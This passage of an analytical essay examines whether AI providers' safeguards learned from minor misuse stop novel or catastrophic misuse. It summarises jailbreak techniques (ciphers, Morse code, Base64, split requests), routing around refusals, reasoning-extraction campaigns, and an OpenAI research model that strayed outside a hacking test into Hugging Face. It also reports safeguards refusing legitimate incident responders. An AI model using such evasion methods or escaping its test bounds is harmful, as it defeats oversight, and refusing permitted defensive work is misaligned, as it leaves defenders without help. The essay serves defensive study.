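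This is the best public evidence that a provider can catch a serious state operation, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic's risk score would have caught this one. Investigators scored the group after seeing the whole case, while a monitor has to decide after the first few requests. The group had also broken into some of its targets before Anthropic stopped it.

Anthropic has since expanded its classifiers to cover techniques associated with high scores, and it is developing ways to recognise an AI agent that carries out a chain of steps, chooses where to go next or works through connected hacking tools. On its most capable models, it now blocks some requests as they arrive, such as those for ransomware or the mass theft of data. It sends riskier dual-use work through a programme that checks whether the user is a genuine defender. It also studies what its strongest model can do before releasing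 it widely, as the anticipation view recommends. It is discussing new categories with the organisation that runs ATT&CK.

These changes seem well aimed, but Anthropic gives no figures on how many more operations they catch. What Anthropic learned from a state's spies may now also help it catch ordinary criminals. According to Anthropic, anyone can download attack frameworks that reproduce much of what GTG-1002 built, and several of the company's recent cases involved such frameworks. This gives Anthropic many chances to test and improve the new detectors, which should also help against the next state that works the same way.

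### Estimating the operations nobody saw

Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals they can't see, could be used to estimate how many skilled operations go undetected. Ecologists catch some fish in a lake, mark them and let them go, then catch a second batch and check how many have marks.

Suppose that over one year an AI provider finds 40 state-linked operations that used its model. A firm that investigates break-ins separately finds 30, and 12 of them are also on the provider's list. The provider therefore found 12 of the firm's 30 cases, or 40%. If it found 40% of all the others too, then its 40 cases are 40% of the total, and the total is 100:

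N = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

Together the two found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different operations, so 42 went unseen by both.

The calculation assumes that every operation is equally easy to find, but skilled evaders are harder to detect. If another 50 operations were too well hidden for either source to find, the three observed numbers would be the same. The estimate would still be 100, but the true total would be 150.

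The estimate is also too low when evasion usually works but not always. Suppose there are 100 careless operations and 100 skilled ones. The provider finds 40% of the careless operations, the firm finds 30%, and each finds 5% of the skilled ones. On average the provider finds 45, the firm finds 35, and about 12 are on both lists. The method then estimates a total of about 129 instead of 200. The provider and the firm would think that together they had found about half of all operations, when they had found a third, and only a tenth of the skilled ones. Careful attackers hide from both sources, so they add to the true total but hardly at all to the overlap.

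Tips between companies have a similar effect. If the provider in the first example told the firm about six operations that the firm would otherwise have missed, the firm would have 36 cases and the overlap would rise to 18. The estimate would fall to 80, although the actual number of operations had not changed. To avoid this, analysts would have to record who found each case first and leave out cases that came from tips.

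Missed matches between the lists have the opposite effect and raise the estimate. Each company has its own names for attackers, and it takes investigators some work to establish that Anthropic's GTG-20006, a Russian group, appears to be the one Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard. If they failed to recognise four of the 12 shared operations, the estimate would rise to 150. Matches can also be missed when a long campaign appears on one company's list for one year and another's for the next. This could happen with a multi-year Chinese espionage campaign against North American research institutions, mentioned by SecurityWeek, which Google described in June 2026.

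So the method would not produce a trustworthy total for skilled attackers. It could still be worth running, because the result is roughly a lower limit on that total if tips and matching errors are under control. A limit far above the number of known operations would be strong evidence for the mismatch view's claim that providers miss the attackers who matter. A result close to the known number would be much weaker evidence against that claim. Investigators could learn more by analyzing careless and careful operations separately, though they would probably find very few careful ones on both lists.

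### What outsiders can check

Almost all of this evidence comes from companies describing their own customers and defences, and outsiders can't see the logs. When Anthropic disclosed GTG-1002, security researchers complained that it had not published indicators they could look for in their own networks. Guru and colleagues anonymised the data in their study of banned accounts, so outsiders can't rescore an account or check whether a different selection would have changed the rise from 33% to 56%.

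Anthropic has since partly addressed the complaint. Its September 2026 report lists indicators for many cases, including domains, network addresses and fake social media accounts. Outside sources also support some of the cases. The Wagner researchers independently confirmed who was involved in the Central African operation, and in 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories had used leaked files to describe the surveillance firm's product. Google has a further advantage because Mandiant's evidence comes from the victims' own computers.

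Companies also have good reasons to withhold some details. They owe their customers privacy, and fully explaining how they caught someone would help future attackers avoid detection. In its biological cases, Anthropic did not name the scientists and laboratories because doing so could expose them to harm, and it does not claim that the scientists intended to cause harm.

But outsiders can use indicators to verify only part of a company's account. A bank can check that a domain sent phishing emails, but not how much of the work Claude did, whether the attribution to a government is right, or how many similar operations the company missed. An independent auditor with access to the logs could examine a random sample of closed cases, including routine ones that no company would choose to publish. The auditor could also collect confidential lists of cases from several companies and run the capture-recapture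 estimate without any company showing its cases to a competitor.

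## Whether safeguards built from past misuse stop new kinds

When a provider catches a scammer and improves its safeguards, it can expect to stop more scammers like him. For these lessons to help prevent a catastrophe, some of the improvements must also work against people who could cause one, and those people may behave nothing like the scammer.

An attack can be new in its method or in its aim. Someone who uses Morse code to ask for a phishing email has an unusual method but a familiar aim, while a plain English request for help weaponising a virus has an aim that fraud investigators have never dealt with. A defence against the Morse code trick could work whatever the attacker wants, so defences against tricks are the most likely way for lessons from scams to help against weapons. Most published tests change the method, so they are weak evidence about whether safeguards stop attacks with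 new aims.

### What a classifier learns from old cases

Suppose a provider trains a classifier on 1,000 requests from phishers and 1,000 harmless requests for business emails, holding back a few hundred of these for testing. The classifier gets 97% of the test requests right. But every phisher in this batch happened to ask for many variants of an email at once, and the harmless users did not. The classifier may have learned only that people who want many variants are phishers. This is overfitting, in which a classifier learns accidental patterns in its training examples instead of what makes the requests harmful. Such a classifier would miss a phisher who asks for one email at a time, and the test would not reveal this because the test requests have the same accidental pattern.

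Even a classifier that hasn't overfit can fail because of distribution shift, a change in the requests it receives after training. Suppose it catches 95% of bank phishing but only 20% of romance scams. When 95% of scam requests are bank phishing and the rest are romance scams, it catches about 91% of the total. If romance scams grow to half, the same classifier catches 57.5%. More varied examples of phishing would reduce overfitting, but to deal with the shift, the provider needs examples of romance scams, either from real cases or from someone who anticipated them.

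*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much ordinary tests overstate classifiers' ability to detect malicious inputs from unfamiliar datasets. Fomin, who works for the security company Zenity, collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 harmless and malicious inputs. The malicious ones included open requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in an email or document for an AI system to read. He trained classifiers on the numbers that a language model computes while it reads an input, then compared their results on inputs from the training datasets with their results on a dataset he had left out of training.

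His main measure is the chance that a classifier rates a random malicious input as more suspicious than a random harmless one. For classifiers built on one of Meta's Llama models, this chance was 0.996 in the ordinary test and 0.912 on datasets they had not seen. They therefore rated the harmless input as more suspicious 8.8% of the time instead of 0.4%, or about 20 times as often. Across four language models, the chance of a correct ranking fell by between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points.

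Results on individual datasets varied much more. The classifier built on the Llama model detected 98.9% of the attacks in one unseen set of prompt injections, while a classifier built on a small model from Alibaba detected none of them. A classifier that scores well on old attacks may therefore catch nearly all of one new kind and miss another completely.

Overfitting is a plausible cause, because the datasets are easy to tell apart. A separate classifier identified an input's dataset 96.6% of the time. Since one dataset consists of harmless office emails, a classifier trained on it could treat anything that looks like an old office email as harmless. But when Fomin removed the shortcuts of this kind that he had found, the results barely changed, and seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap. He does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. His test may also understate how hard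 a new kind of attack is to detect, since the remaining training datasets can contain attacks much like those in the one he left out.

### Learning from one example

In 2024, Peng and colleagues tested a fast way to learn from new jailbreaks. They assumed that some jailbreaks would always succeed at first, because attackers had publicly broken some of the best defences within hours of their release. They proposed that providers watch for successful jailbreaks and quickly block others of the same kind.

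Their method needs very few real cases. A language model looks at one successful jailbreak, summarises how it works, and writes similar ones for other harmful purposes. The researchers had it write 1,000 attempts for each of six strategies from earlier research. The attacker can write the request in a cipher, steer a conversation gradually towards a forbidden subject, or fill the prompt with examples of a model giving harmful answers. The attacker can also ask for a warning in place of a refusal, hide the request inside a task such as completing a table, or have a second model rewrite the request until it works.

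The researchers used these strategies to attack three models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and smaller ones from Meta and Mistral, each with a classifier that read requests before the model did. They compared five defences that could learn from the observed and generated jailbreaks:

- filters that look for patterns of text
- further training for the classifier
- a simpler classifier that works on a numerical summary of the request
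- showing the classifier the five most similar known attacks each time it makes a decision
- a protective instruction added to the end of the user's request.

Further training worked best. With one observed example of each strategy, it cut the success rate of new attempts using the same strategies more than 240-fold, and that of altered versions more than 15-fold. Without the generated examples, about 12% of attacks in the two tests combined still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when they were included. The researchers set the classifier's threshold so that harmless users were refused about as often as before.

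The altered attacks really did differ from the originals. In the cipher strategy, for example, the attacker switched from shifting the letters of the alphabet to Morse code. The text filters, which had done very well against the original attacks, did much worse against the altered ones. But each altered attack belonged to a family that the defence had been trained on. Peng and colleagues did not train a defence on five strategies and test it on the sixth, so the 15-fold figure measures protection against variations on a known attack and gives no estimate of protection against a new kind.

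The experiment does give the learning view some support, because the harmful purposes in the training attacks differed from those in the test attacks, although both came from the same general list. The classifier had therefore learned, at least in part, to recognise the tricks themselves, and could block a trick when somebody used it for another purpose. If a provider blocks a jailbreak that is popular among scammers, that jailbreak will also fail for a would-be bioterrorist who copies it from the same forum.

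Peng and colleagues caution that rapid response alone may be inadequate when a single harmful answer could directly cause substantial harm, because the provider can respond only after somebody has succeeded. The method suits cases where an attacker needs many exchanges over a long period, since the provider may fix the weakness before he finishes. It also works better if people tend to use a jailbreak for trivial things, such as making the model repeat a swear word, before anyone uses it for something dangerous.

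That last condition is a small-scale version of the learning view. It probably holds for jailbreaks that people share publicly, because many more people want to make a chatbot swear than want to build a weapon. It fails when an attacker invents a jailbreak and tells nobody. The experiment also assumed that the provider could look at an answer the model had already sent and recognise that a jailbreak had succeeded. This is easy when the answer contains a swear word, but harder when it explains a laboratory technique that a student might also ask about.

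### Attacks from outside the known families

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) is the closest later test of this idea. Its dataset contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated between February and December 2023. A detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

Retraining solved most of this problem. Each week, the researchers retrained the detector on new requests that it had labelled itself. With false alarms held at 0.1% of harmless requests, this reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%. Retraining on human labels did no better. As long as attacks change slowly, then, a provider can keep up with them by retraining on its own traffic, without paying people to label it.

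The researchers next tested the retrained detector on two kinds of attack missing from their data. Both use a program to search for text that gets a model to stop refusing, and the results can look quite unlike anything a person would write. Of the attacks that got a harmful answer, the detector caught 14% of one kind and 10% of the other.

Piet and colleagues built a second system that tests what a jailbreak does rather than how it looks. When a model gives a harmful answer, the system replaces the user's question with ten other harmful questions, one at a time, and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. If the model's answers cover at least five types of harm, the system classifies the surrounding text as a jailbreak. This system caught 79% and 51% of the successful new attacks. It did worse than the retrained detector on familiar jailbreaks, so a provider would want both.

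The second system's advantage suggests that a defence transfers better when it relies on something attackers can't easily change. A jailbreak can have any wording, but it has to make the model answer. This approach works only if somebody first gets a harmful answer and another program recognises it as harmful. It would not detect Sørensen's hypothetical scientist, who needs no jailbreak.

The favourable result on slow change deserves some caution too. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks were simulated traffic, drawn from 76 prompts on one website according to user votes. Real attackers may change their methods faster. The researchers also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector.

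Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested publicly downloadable classifiers from companies such as Meta, Google and Alibaba. He used 1,300 prompts from published collections and 145 he wrote for the study. Most of the new prompts presented a harmful request as normal professional work. In one, someone claiming to work for a supplier asks how to get into a company's supplier database. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, which had the best overall score, judged 91.0% of the published prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

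The comparison exaggerates the problem for some of the other classifiers. Around 40% of the published prompts were harmless, but only ten of the new ones were, so a classifier that lets almost everything through would do much better on the published set. Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, but it blocked only 21.8% of harmful prompts overall, so it was probably not good at detecting the published ones either. This does not explain the result for Qwen3Guard, which blocked 82% of all harmful prompts.

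Qwen3Guard's developers may have trained it on some of the published prompts, which would make the 91.0% misleading. Young suspects this but acknowledges he can't prove it. The new prompts may also be harder, since he wrote them in styles he expected to succeed. Some are also ambiguous. A real supplier might ask about the database, and a classifier that reads only that question has little reason to block it.

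*Reflex-Guard* (2026) reports a narrower test, in which a small, fast classifier transferred unevenly to three families of attack outside its training data. It caught all 60 prompts with strings of random-looking text and all 100 harmful prompts in Base64, a standard encoding, but missed all 60 prompts that broke a harmful request into pieces. The Base64 result benefited from preparation, since the developers had expected that attack and built in a step to decode it. When they lowered the threshold for blocking from 0.25 to 0.03, the classifier caught all three families, though probably with more false alarms. A provider would not know that it needed the lower threshold until it had seen the attack that the classifier missed.

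*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that a version of LlamaGuard stopped 72% of plainly worded harmful requests but did substantially worse when researchers applied three jailbreaks it had not seen in training to the same requests. Good results on known jailbreaks can therefore be misleading. In the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), jailbreaks raised the average share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%, but three models gave fewer unsafe answers with the jailbreaks than without. Perhaps those models have learned to treat jailbreak-like wording as suspicious, which would be useful but would not protect them from an attack with unfamiliar wording.

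Attackers who can study a defence and adapt to it have broken many published ones, so all these results may overstate how well safeguards work against determined attackers. They may also understate what large providers can do, because most of the tests used small or freely available classifiers. Large providers have more data, and some, like Anthropic with its constitutional classifiers, train on attacks they generate as well as ones they have seen.

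Nobody seems to have published the most important test here, which is to train a classifier only on minor misuse and then try it on attempts at catastrophic misuse. A provider could run this test without waiting for a real case by training one classifier on fraud, spam and petty hacking, leaving another without that training, and having a red team of biologists attack both. Half of the red team would use jailbreaks that are common among scammers, and the other half would ask plain technical questions. If the training helped only against the first half, that would suggest that lessons from scams carry over only when attackers use familiar jailbreaks. If it helped against both halves, that would be evidence against the mismatch view.

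### How often the next case will be new

The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed it while breaking German codes in the Second World War. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations.

Suppose a provider has recorded 1,000 incidents of misuse and sorted them into kinds, and 40 of the incidents are the only ones of their kind. The estimate is then:

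P(new kind) ≈ 40 / 1,000 = 4%

The provider can take each incident out of its file in turn and check whether any of the other 999 is of the same kind. For 40 of the 1,000 incidents, none is. If the next incident comes from the same source as the first 1,000, it should have about the same 4% chance of being a new kind. The provider should therefore expect about four of the next 100 incidents to be of kinds missing from its file.

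The estimate depends on how finely the provider sorts its incidents. If it counts phishing in each language as a separate kind, more kinds will appear only once, and the estimate will rise. The provider would do better to count an incident as a new kind only if existing safeguards fail to stop it. A Danish version of a familiar scam would then not count as new if the same classifier catches it.

A more serious problem is that the file contains only the incidents the provider noticed. Suppose its safeguards detect 90% of attempts of familiar kinds but only 15% of attempts of new kinds, which is close to what Piet and colleagues found for their retrained detector. If 200 out of every 1,000 attempts are of new kinds, the provider detects 30 of those and 720 of the 800 familiar ones. It would conclude that 4% of attempts (30 of 750) are of new kinds, when the true figure is 20%.

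The largest gap is that, even with a perfect detector, the estimate would cover only the population that produced the incidents. The 40 kinds that appeared once reflect how varied the provider's present attackers are. That number would be the same whether no virologists or 50 were considering an attack, because a virologist who has not yet misused the model has added nothing to the file. The file also leaves out people who use downloaded models in private.

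Piet and colleagues deliberately limited *JailbreaksOverTime* to general-purpose, human-written jailbreaks that fit in a single message. In the simulated part, the same 76 prompts recur across 3,000 samples, so a Good–Turing estimate of the chance of seeing a new kind would probably be low. That estimate would not have helped anyone anticipate the machine-written attacks, most of which the detector then missed. Similarly, a low estimate from fraud cases would be reassuring about next month's fraud but not about biological misuse.

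### Five biological cases

Few real cases of experts using a model for sensitive biology are public. The best account is Anthropic's September 2026 report, which describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm, and the same research could serve medicine or public health.

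The cases are useful because they involve people the safeguard was not designed to stop. Anthropic had aimed the safeguards on its earlier models mostly at novices who might try to recreate known weapons, since tests showed that those models could not meaningfully help an expert with dangerous research. The people in these cases were working scientists, some of whom were studying substances that nobody has used as weapons. Anthropic had built its classifiers without waiting for incidents, so whatever the cases show about new kinds of misuse applies to both the anticipation view and the learning view.

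In one case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project would have made a virus more dangerous, and the application said the work would take place at a military research institute. Although the classifier had stopped all the related exchanges, Anthropic investigated further and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. The platform's developers had set up another company's model to answer requests Claude would refuse.

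Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The developers then changed the platform to send biological questions to more permissive models, and Claude wrote much of the code for this after they described the change as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals. Claude also helped edit some of the project's later research papers. The classifier had worked on the subject it was built for, but the project continued with help from other models, and from Claude on tasks that looked harmless.

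Safeguards had more limited success in another case. A researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work, so all the exchanges took place on two of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judges that these models mainly gave clerical help with analyzing data and with planning and designing studies, and much less help than a stronger model would have. The classifiers limited the help available without Anthropic having to identify the researcher first. This benefit will shrink if the least protected models or downloadable models become more capable.

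In the remaining three cases, the classifiers let most or all of the work through. A reseller's customer used Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, to draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The application was for research on a family of viruses, and the classifier allowed it because the stated purpose was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

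In the other two cases, researchers in state-supported programmes used computational methods to design or alter natural toxins, mostly with medical aims. One researcher told Claude to describe the substances vaguely in official progress reports. The classifier mostly did not interfere. Anthropic says this was "by design", because it built the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. New compounds that could become either medicines or poisons were outside that purpose.

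These cases give the learning view some support. Anthropic banned the toxin researchers for using Claude from unsupported countries, not for their biology. It also traced the reseller's logins to internet addresses that a banned network of fake accounts had used. Fraud investigators routinely check locations and shared addresses, and the same checks applied to virologists without any change. Anthropic does not say whether these checks also first alerted it to the researchers. The checks would not have caught a scientist in a supported country.

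The five cases were chosen because they were interesting, so they can't show how often this happens. To get a broader picture, Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and only some had notable potential for harm. A classifier that blocked all 35 would have stopped the worrying ones, but most of the research it blocked would have been harmless.

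### The argument for trusted access

Anthropic concluded from these cases that it should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has vetted, because classifiers alone can't reliably tell what people intend to do with them.

If harmless and dangerous users send exactly the same words, a classifier that reads only those words has to treat them alike, no matter how many examples it was trained on. If it blocks 80% of such requests from dangerous users, it also blocks 80% of them from everyone else. A better classifier can help when the two groups write differently. Otherwise, the provider needs information beyond the words of the request.

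Under trusted access, the provider checks who users are before giving them advanced help. Suppose 1,000 legitimate researchers and two dangerous users want the same help. With only a classifier, the provider would have to refuse everyone to stop both dangerous users. If it instead checks identities and institutions, and admits 950 researchers and one dangerous user, it stops the other dangerous user while refusing 50 researchers. These numbers are invented, and the benefit depends entirely on how good the checks are.

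Anthropic would combine the two safeguards. Classifiers would still guard the most dangerous content, and trusted access would open up other advanced biology to people with a legitimate use for it. The provider would also keep enough data to identify misuse afterwards. The platform in the first case had hidden the content of its requests by sending its traffic through a service that retained no data.

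Trusted access has an important advantage against new kinds of misuse because the provider doesn't have to recognise the attack. The provider decides who may use a capability before anyone asks a question, so the same safeguard applies to novel and familiar toxins. However, legitimate users have to show they can be trusted even when their questions are innocent. That will be hardest for independent researchers, small laboratories and scientists in countries where a provider can't easily verify an institution. Trusted access also doesn't stop an insider with good credentials, or someone who can get the same help from a more permissive model, as the customers of the covert platform could.

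Anthropic also learned from these cases, though not quite in the way the learning view describes. The cases involved biological research that had done no known harm, and Redwood Research had proposed identity checks for users of advanced biology years earlier without any such cases. There is no sign in the account that scams or phishing led Anthropic to its conclusion. Dealing with fraud did give the company experience with false identities, stolen accounts and resellers, which a trusted access programme has to keep out.

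A provider could measure how much experience investigating fraud helps staff screen applications for access. Red teams would apply with forged or borrowed credentials while real researchers applied in the usual way, and the provider would count how many of each it admitted. If staff who had investigated fraud rejected more impostors than other staff did, without turning away more researchers, practice on minor misuse would have improved a defence against catastrophic misuse, even though no classifier had learned anything about biology.

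## Whether attackers or defenders learn faster

A provider can learn a lot from fraud cases and still fall behind attackers who learn more from them. When a provider blocks a request or bans an account, it gets an example of misuse to study, and the attacker finds out that something he did failed. The table shows what each side can learn from four common events, how soon it can act, and who else may benefit.

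| Event | What the attacker learns | What the defender learns | Who else can learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model refuses a request | That wording failed. He can try another within seconds. | Perhaps nothing, unless somebody notices the attempt. An improved classifier also needs training and testing. | Other attackers, if he posts the wording that eventually works |
| A provider bans an account | Something gave him away, though he has to guess what. He may be back within days. | Which cards, addresses and habits he used. Investigators can look for them in other accounts at once. | Other providers, if the first one shares indicators |
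| A security product blocks malware | That version no longer works. AI agents can start rebuilding it immediately. | What the file looks like. The next update protects every customer who installs it. | Other security companies, if the first one publishes indicators |
| A software maker fixes a flaw | Where the flaw was. He can attack users who have not installed the fix, sometimes within days. | How to close the hole, though many users install fixes late. | Everybody, including other attackers |

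Attackers can usually act sooner because they lose little when an attempt fails. Before a provider changes a classifier, it has to check that the new version won't block thousands of harmless users. But the change then applies to every account, so attackers can be quicker and still fall behind if they keep their best tricks secret and each has to learn alone.

### Malware that agents rebuild

The most striking case of attackers learning fast is GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group whose AI agents rebuilt its malware until no security product recognised it. According to Anthropic, the agents kept checking whether any product had begun to detect the group's tools, and put each rebuilt version on disposable servers for use in attacks. The people in the group stepped in mostly to refine the agents' instructions. Some of the malware also froze security updates on the victim's computer so that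 it would not receive new detections.

Defenders used to slow attackers down by adding a detection, but Anthropic concludes that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders". It qualifies its stronger claim, that capable attackers can now get round detections faster than defenders can release them, with "at least in theory". Anthropic doesn't state how long a rebuild took or how many the group completed. It gives dates only for the report as a whole, which covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

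News coverage doesn't fill this gap. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, repeats the hedge and gives no duration. The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine* mentions an August report in which Microsoft said AI had helped with a significant part of the group's operations. That supports Anthropic's account of heavy AI use but doesn't establish any particular speed.

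The faster attackers can rebuild malware after it is blocked, the more of the time it goes undetected. Suppose a security company takes two days to detect and block a new version for its customers. If programmers need two weeks to rebuild the malware, it goes undetected for two days out of every 16, or 12.5% of the time. If AI agents need six hours, it goes undetected for 48 hours out of every 54, or 89% of the time. The company would have to cut its response time to six hours to bring that down to half.

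A rebuilt file still has to do the same job, such as copying passwords out of a browser, so defences that respond to what a program does should last longer than ones that recognise a particular file. The group also ran its agents on Claude, which let Anthropic watch them and cut them off. An antivirus company could not have done this, and Anthropic would lose the ability if the group moved the work to a downloaded model.

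A commentary in Lawfare argues that other groups will also recover faster. The security company Bitdefender had described the malware of a group called SilkParasite and published indicators for it. According to the commentary, such exposure would once have set the group back significantly, but with AI it will return "relatively quickly". Researchers could check this forecast by measuring how long exposed groups take to resume attacks.

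Attackers also learn from fixes. A campaign that probably used a language model reached hundreds of organisations four days after two flaws in PaperCut, a print management program, became public, according to IT-Administrator's *Google warnt*. The number of exploits, or code that attacks a flaw, nearly doubled between January and August 2026. The number of exploits for flaws without a fix grew less, from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026, though it reached 22 in August.

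Many AI-written exploits don't work, so a rising count of exploits overstates how much attackers have learned. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that hundreds of useless exploits appeared online after official fixes came out in October for two flaws in PHP, a language behind many websites. Defenders still had to check each one, so AI wasted effort on both sides.

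### Getting back in after a ban

An organised reseller may lose little from a ban. The operator of the covert biology platform returned within days of being banned, even though Anthropic had also worked with partners to take down the relays that disguised the location of the platform's users, and had shared its findings with other AI companies. Within weeks, the operator was using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform, while its customers still reached Claude through partner services.

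The developers also used Claude's refusals to test their platform. Before releasing a new version, they sent it prompts that Claude normally rejects, and the version failed if any of those prompts reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. Every customer therefore benefited from what the developers had learned about which prompts to keep away from Claude.

Other organisations prepare for bans. Anthropic accuses several Chinese AI companies of illicit distillation, or secretly training their own models on Claude's answers. It reports that Alibaba used two main pools of false accounts for this, and that when Anthropic banned the first pool, which held nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. US security agencies accused Chinese companies of systematic distillation in the same week, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking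 campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, but the detailed figures come from Anthropic.

One laboratory, which Anthropic does not name, tried to extract the reasoning that Claude works through before it answers. It sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique. The vast majority failed, but the laboratory then used the techniques that had worked in a larger campaign.

With this much trial and error, attackers can succeed even if very few techniques work. Suppose one technique in 1,000 works, and the provider closes an account after 100 attempts. An attacker with one account has about a 10% chance of finding a working technique (1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 0.095). With seven accounts, the chance is about 50%, and with 12,000 attempts the attacker should find about 12 working techniques. Stopping 99.9% of techniques therefore protects a provider only if attackers struggle to get new accounts.

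These laboratories are companies with large staffs, so their persistence may not be typical. A lone would-be bioterrorist is unlikely to run 12,000 tests, but could use a technique that someone else had published.

### The trade in stolen keys

Attackers can get around the shortage of accounts by using stolen API keys. A thief can sell a key or use it for his own work, in which case the owner is billed and the requests appear under the owner's name. Keys are often easy to find, because customers leave them in public code, phone apps and chatbots. One operator linked to ShinyHunters downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys. The French-speaking activist who attacked political parties wrote a scanner that collected exposed keys, and he rotated among them so that his requests blended in with the owners' requests.

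The losses can be large. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lost control of a key for about three weeks after an attacker got an exposed AI agent to reveal it. METR valued the stolen usage at about $600,000, according to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*. Help Net Security reports thefts that cost victims more than $100,000 in a day and as much as $1 million in total. In another case, a network of hijacked computers made millions of requests in about 24 hours before somebody revoked the keys. An owner who watches for unusual spending can shorten a theft, but the thief can then switch to another key.

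Underground shops pool stolen keys and use them to sell access to AI models. Google found prices between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens on Russian- and Chinese-language markets, where sellers also offered models with their safeguards disabled. Some sellers cheat their buyers. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude, but passed customers' requests to a different model and stole the customers' Anthropic credentials.

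The average advertised price of a stolen AI account more than doubled during 2026. Google saw more sellers as well as more buyers, which fits growing demand better than a shortage caused by bans and revoked keys. Accounts may also be worth more because they give access to stronger models. Google considers the cost of access one of the main barriers for attackers, Help Net Security reports, so higher prices should keep some of them out whatever caused the increase.

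For catastrophic misuse, the most dangerous key to lose would be that of a customer with trusted access. Anthropic has seen groups try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes. The criminals who attacked about thirty AI companies tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. That is encouraging, but Anthropic can report only the attempts it knows about.

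### What defenders gained

Anthropic used these cases to improve its classifiers and monitoring, and some attackers ended up with weaker models as a result. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, first tried to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model. It gave up after the model's safeguards degraded its results, and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. Anthropic says that Zhipu's employees chose these models because they thought the safeguards were weaker. The bird flu researcher also had to use weaker models, but Zhipu may have found an equally good one elsewhere. If so, Anthropic protected its own model but moved the problem to a competitor.

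Anthropic also made extraction harder by changing its products. Claude now summarises its reasoning, and the summaries are less useful for training another model. Fable 5.1 stops new API accounts from editing the parts of a conversation that come before the reasoning, which attackers often did to make a model reveal its reasoning. An attacker can't undo these changes by opening another account. They will probably keep making copying harder, but they have no obvious use against someone who wants help with a virus.

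Linking accounts is more promising, because an attacker can change a prompt in seconds but needs time and money to get new servers, cards and identities. A French advertising company ran about 70 fake news sites that looked independent, but Anthropic traced them to one account because the company hosted them all behind a single deployment. Anthropic also tries to identify the organisation behind suspicious accounts, so that it can act against the whole group instead of banning accounts one by one. Its systems can require proof of identity from accounts that show signs of resale or of use from unsupported countries. However, the biology platform's quick return suggests that a well-organised reseller may need only a few days to set up again.

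Defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. According to iAfrica, Google has built two experimental tools for this, Big Sleep to find flaws and CodeMender to repair them. The benefit depends on how quickly users install the repairs. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, told Hindustan Times that defenders will have to use AI agents or risk falling behind. Google sells such tools, but the four days in the PaperCut case support his point.

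### Safeguards that blocked the defenders

Tighter safeguards can also slow defenders down. In July 2026, an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Milner and Weinberger write in *AI defenders are fighting under rules their attackers don’t have* that when the company's defenders asked AI for help, "their assistant refused".

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) largely confirms this but describes a narrower problem. The company had already detected the break-in, partly with language models that sort security alerts. To analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, it then sent large amounts of attack code and commands to leading models through commercial services. The providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable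 model that it ran on its own computers, and finished in hours what would usually take days.

The refusals therefore hampered the investigation but not the detection, and they came from more than one model. Hugging Face does not name the models or say how much time it lost before it switched. It also says the episode is "not an argument against safety measures" on hosted models, and recommends that companies have a suitable model ready on their own computers before an attack. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, was harsher in an interview with Fortune (2026), calling the leading American companies' models dangerous to use for defence during an attack. His company's business is built around open models, so he has a commercial interest in this argument.

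OpenAI later disclosed that the intruder was one of its own research models, which had strayed outside a test of its hacking abilities. This was an accident, but a criminal attack would have left investigators the same kind of evidence to analyse. Vectra AI, a security company, reports that OpenAI afterwards admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which places fewer restrictions on security work. A hospital or a small water company would need the same access before an attack, because it would have no time to apply during one. If providers respond to each hacking case by blocking more attack code without expanding trusted access, they will also hinder investigators, which will offset part of what they gain against attackers.

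### Competitive adaptation

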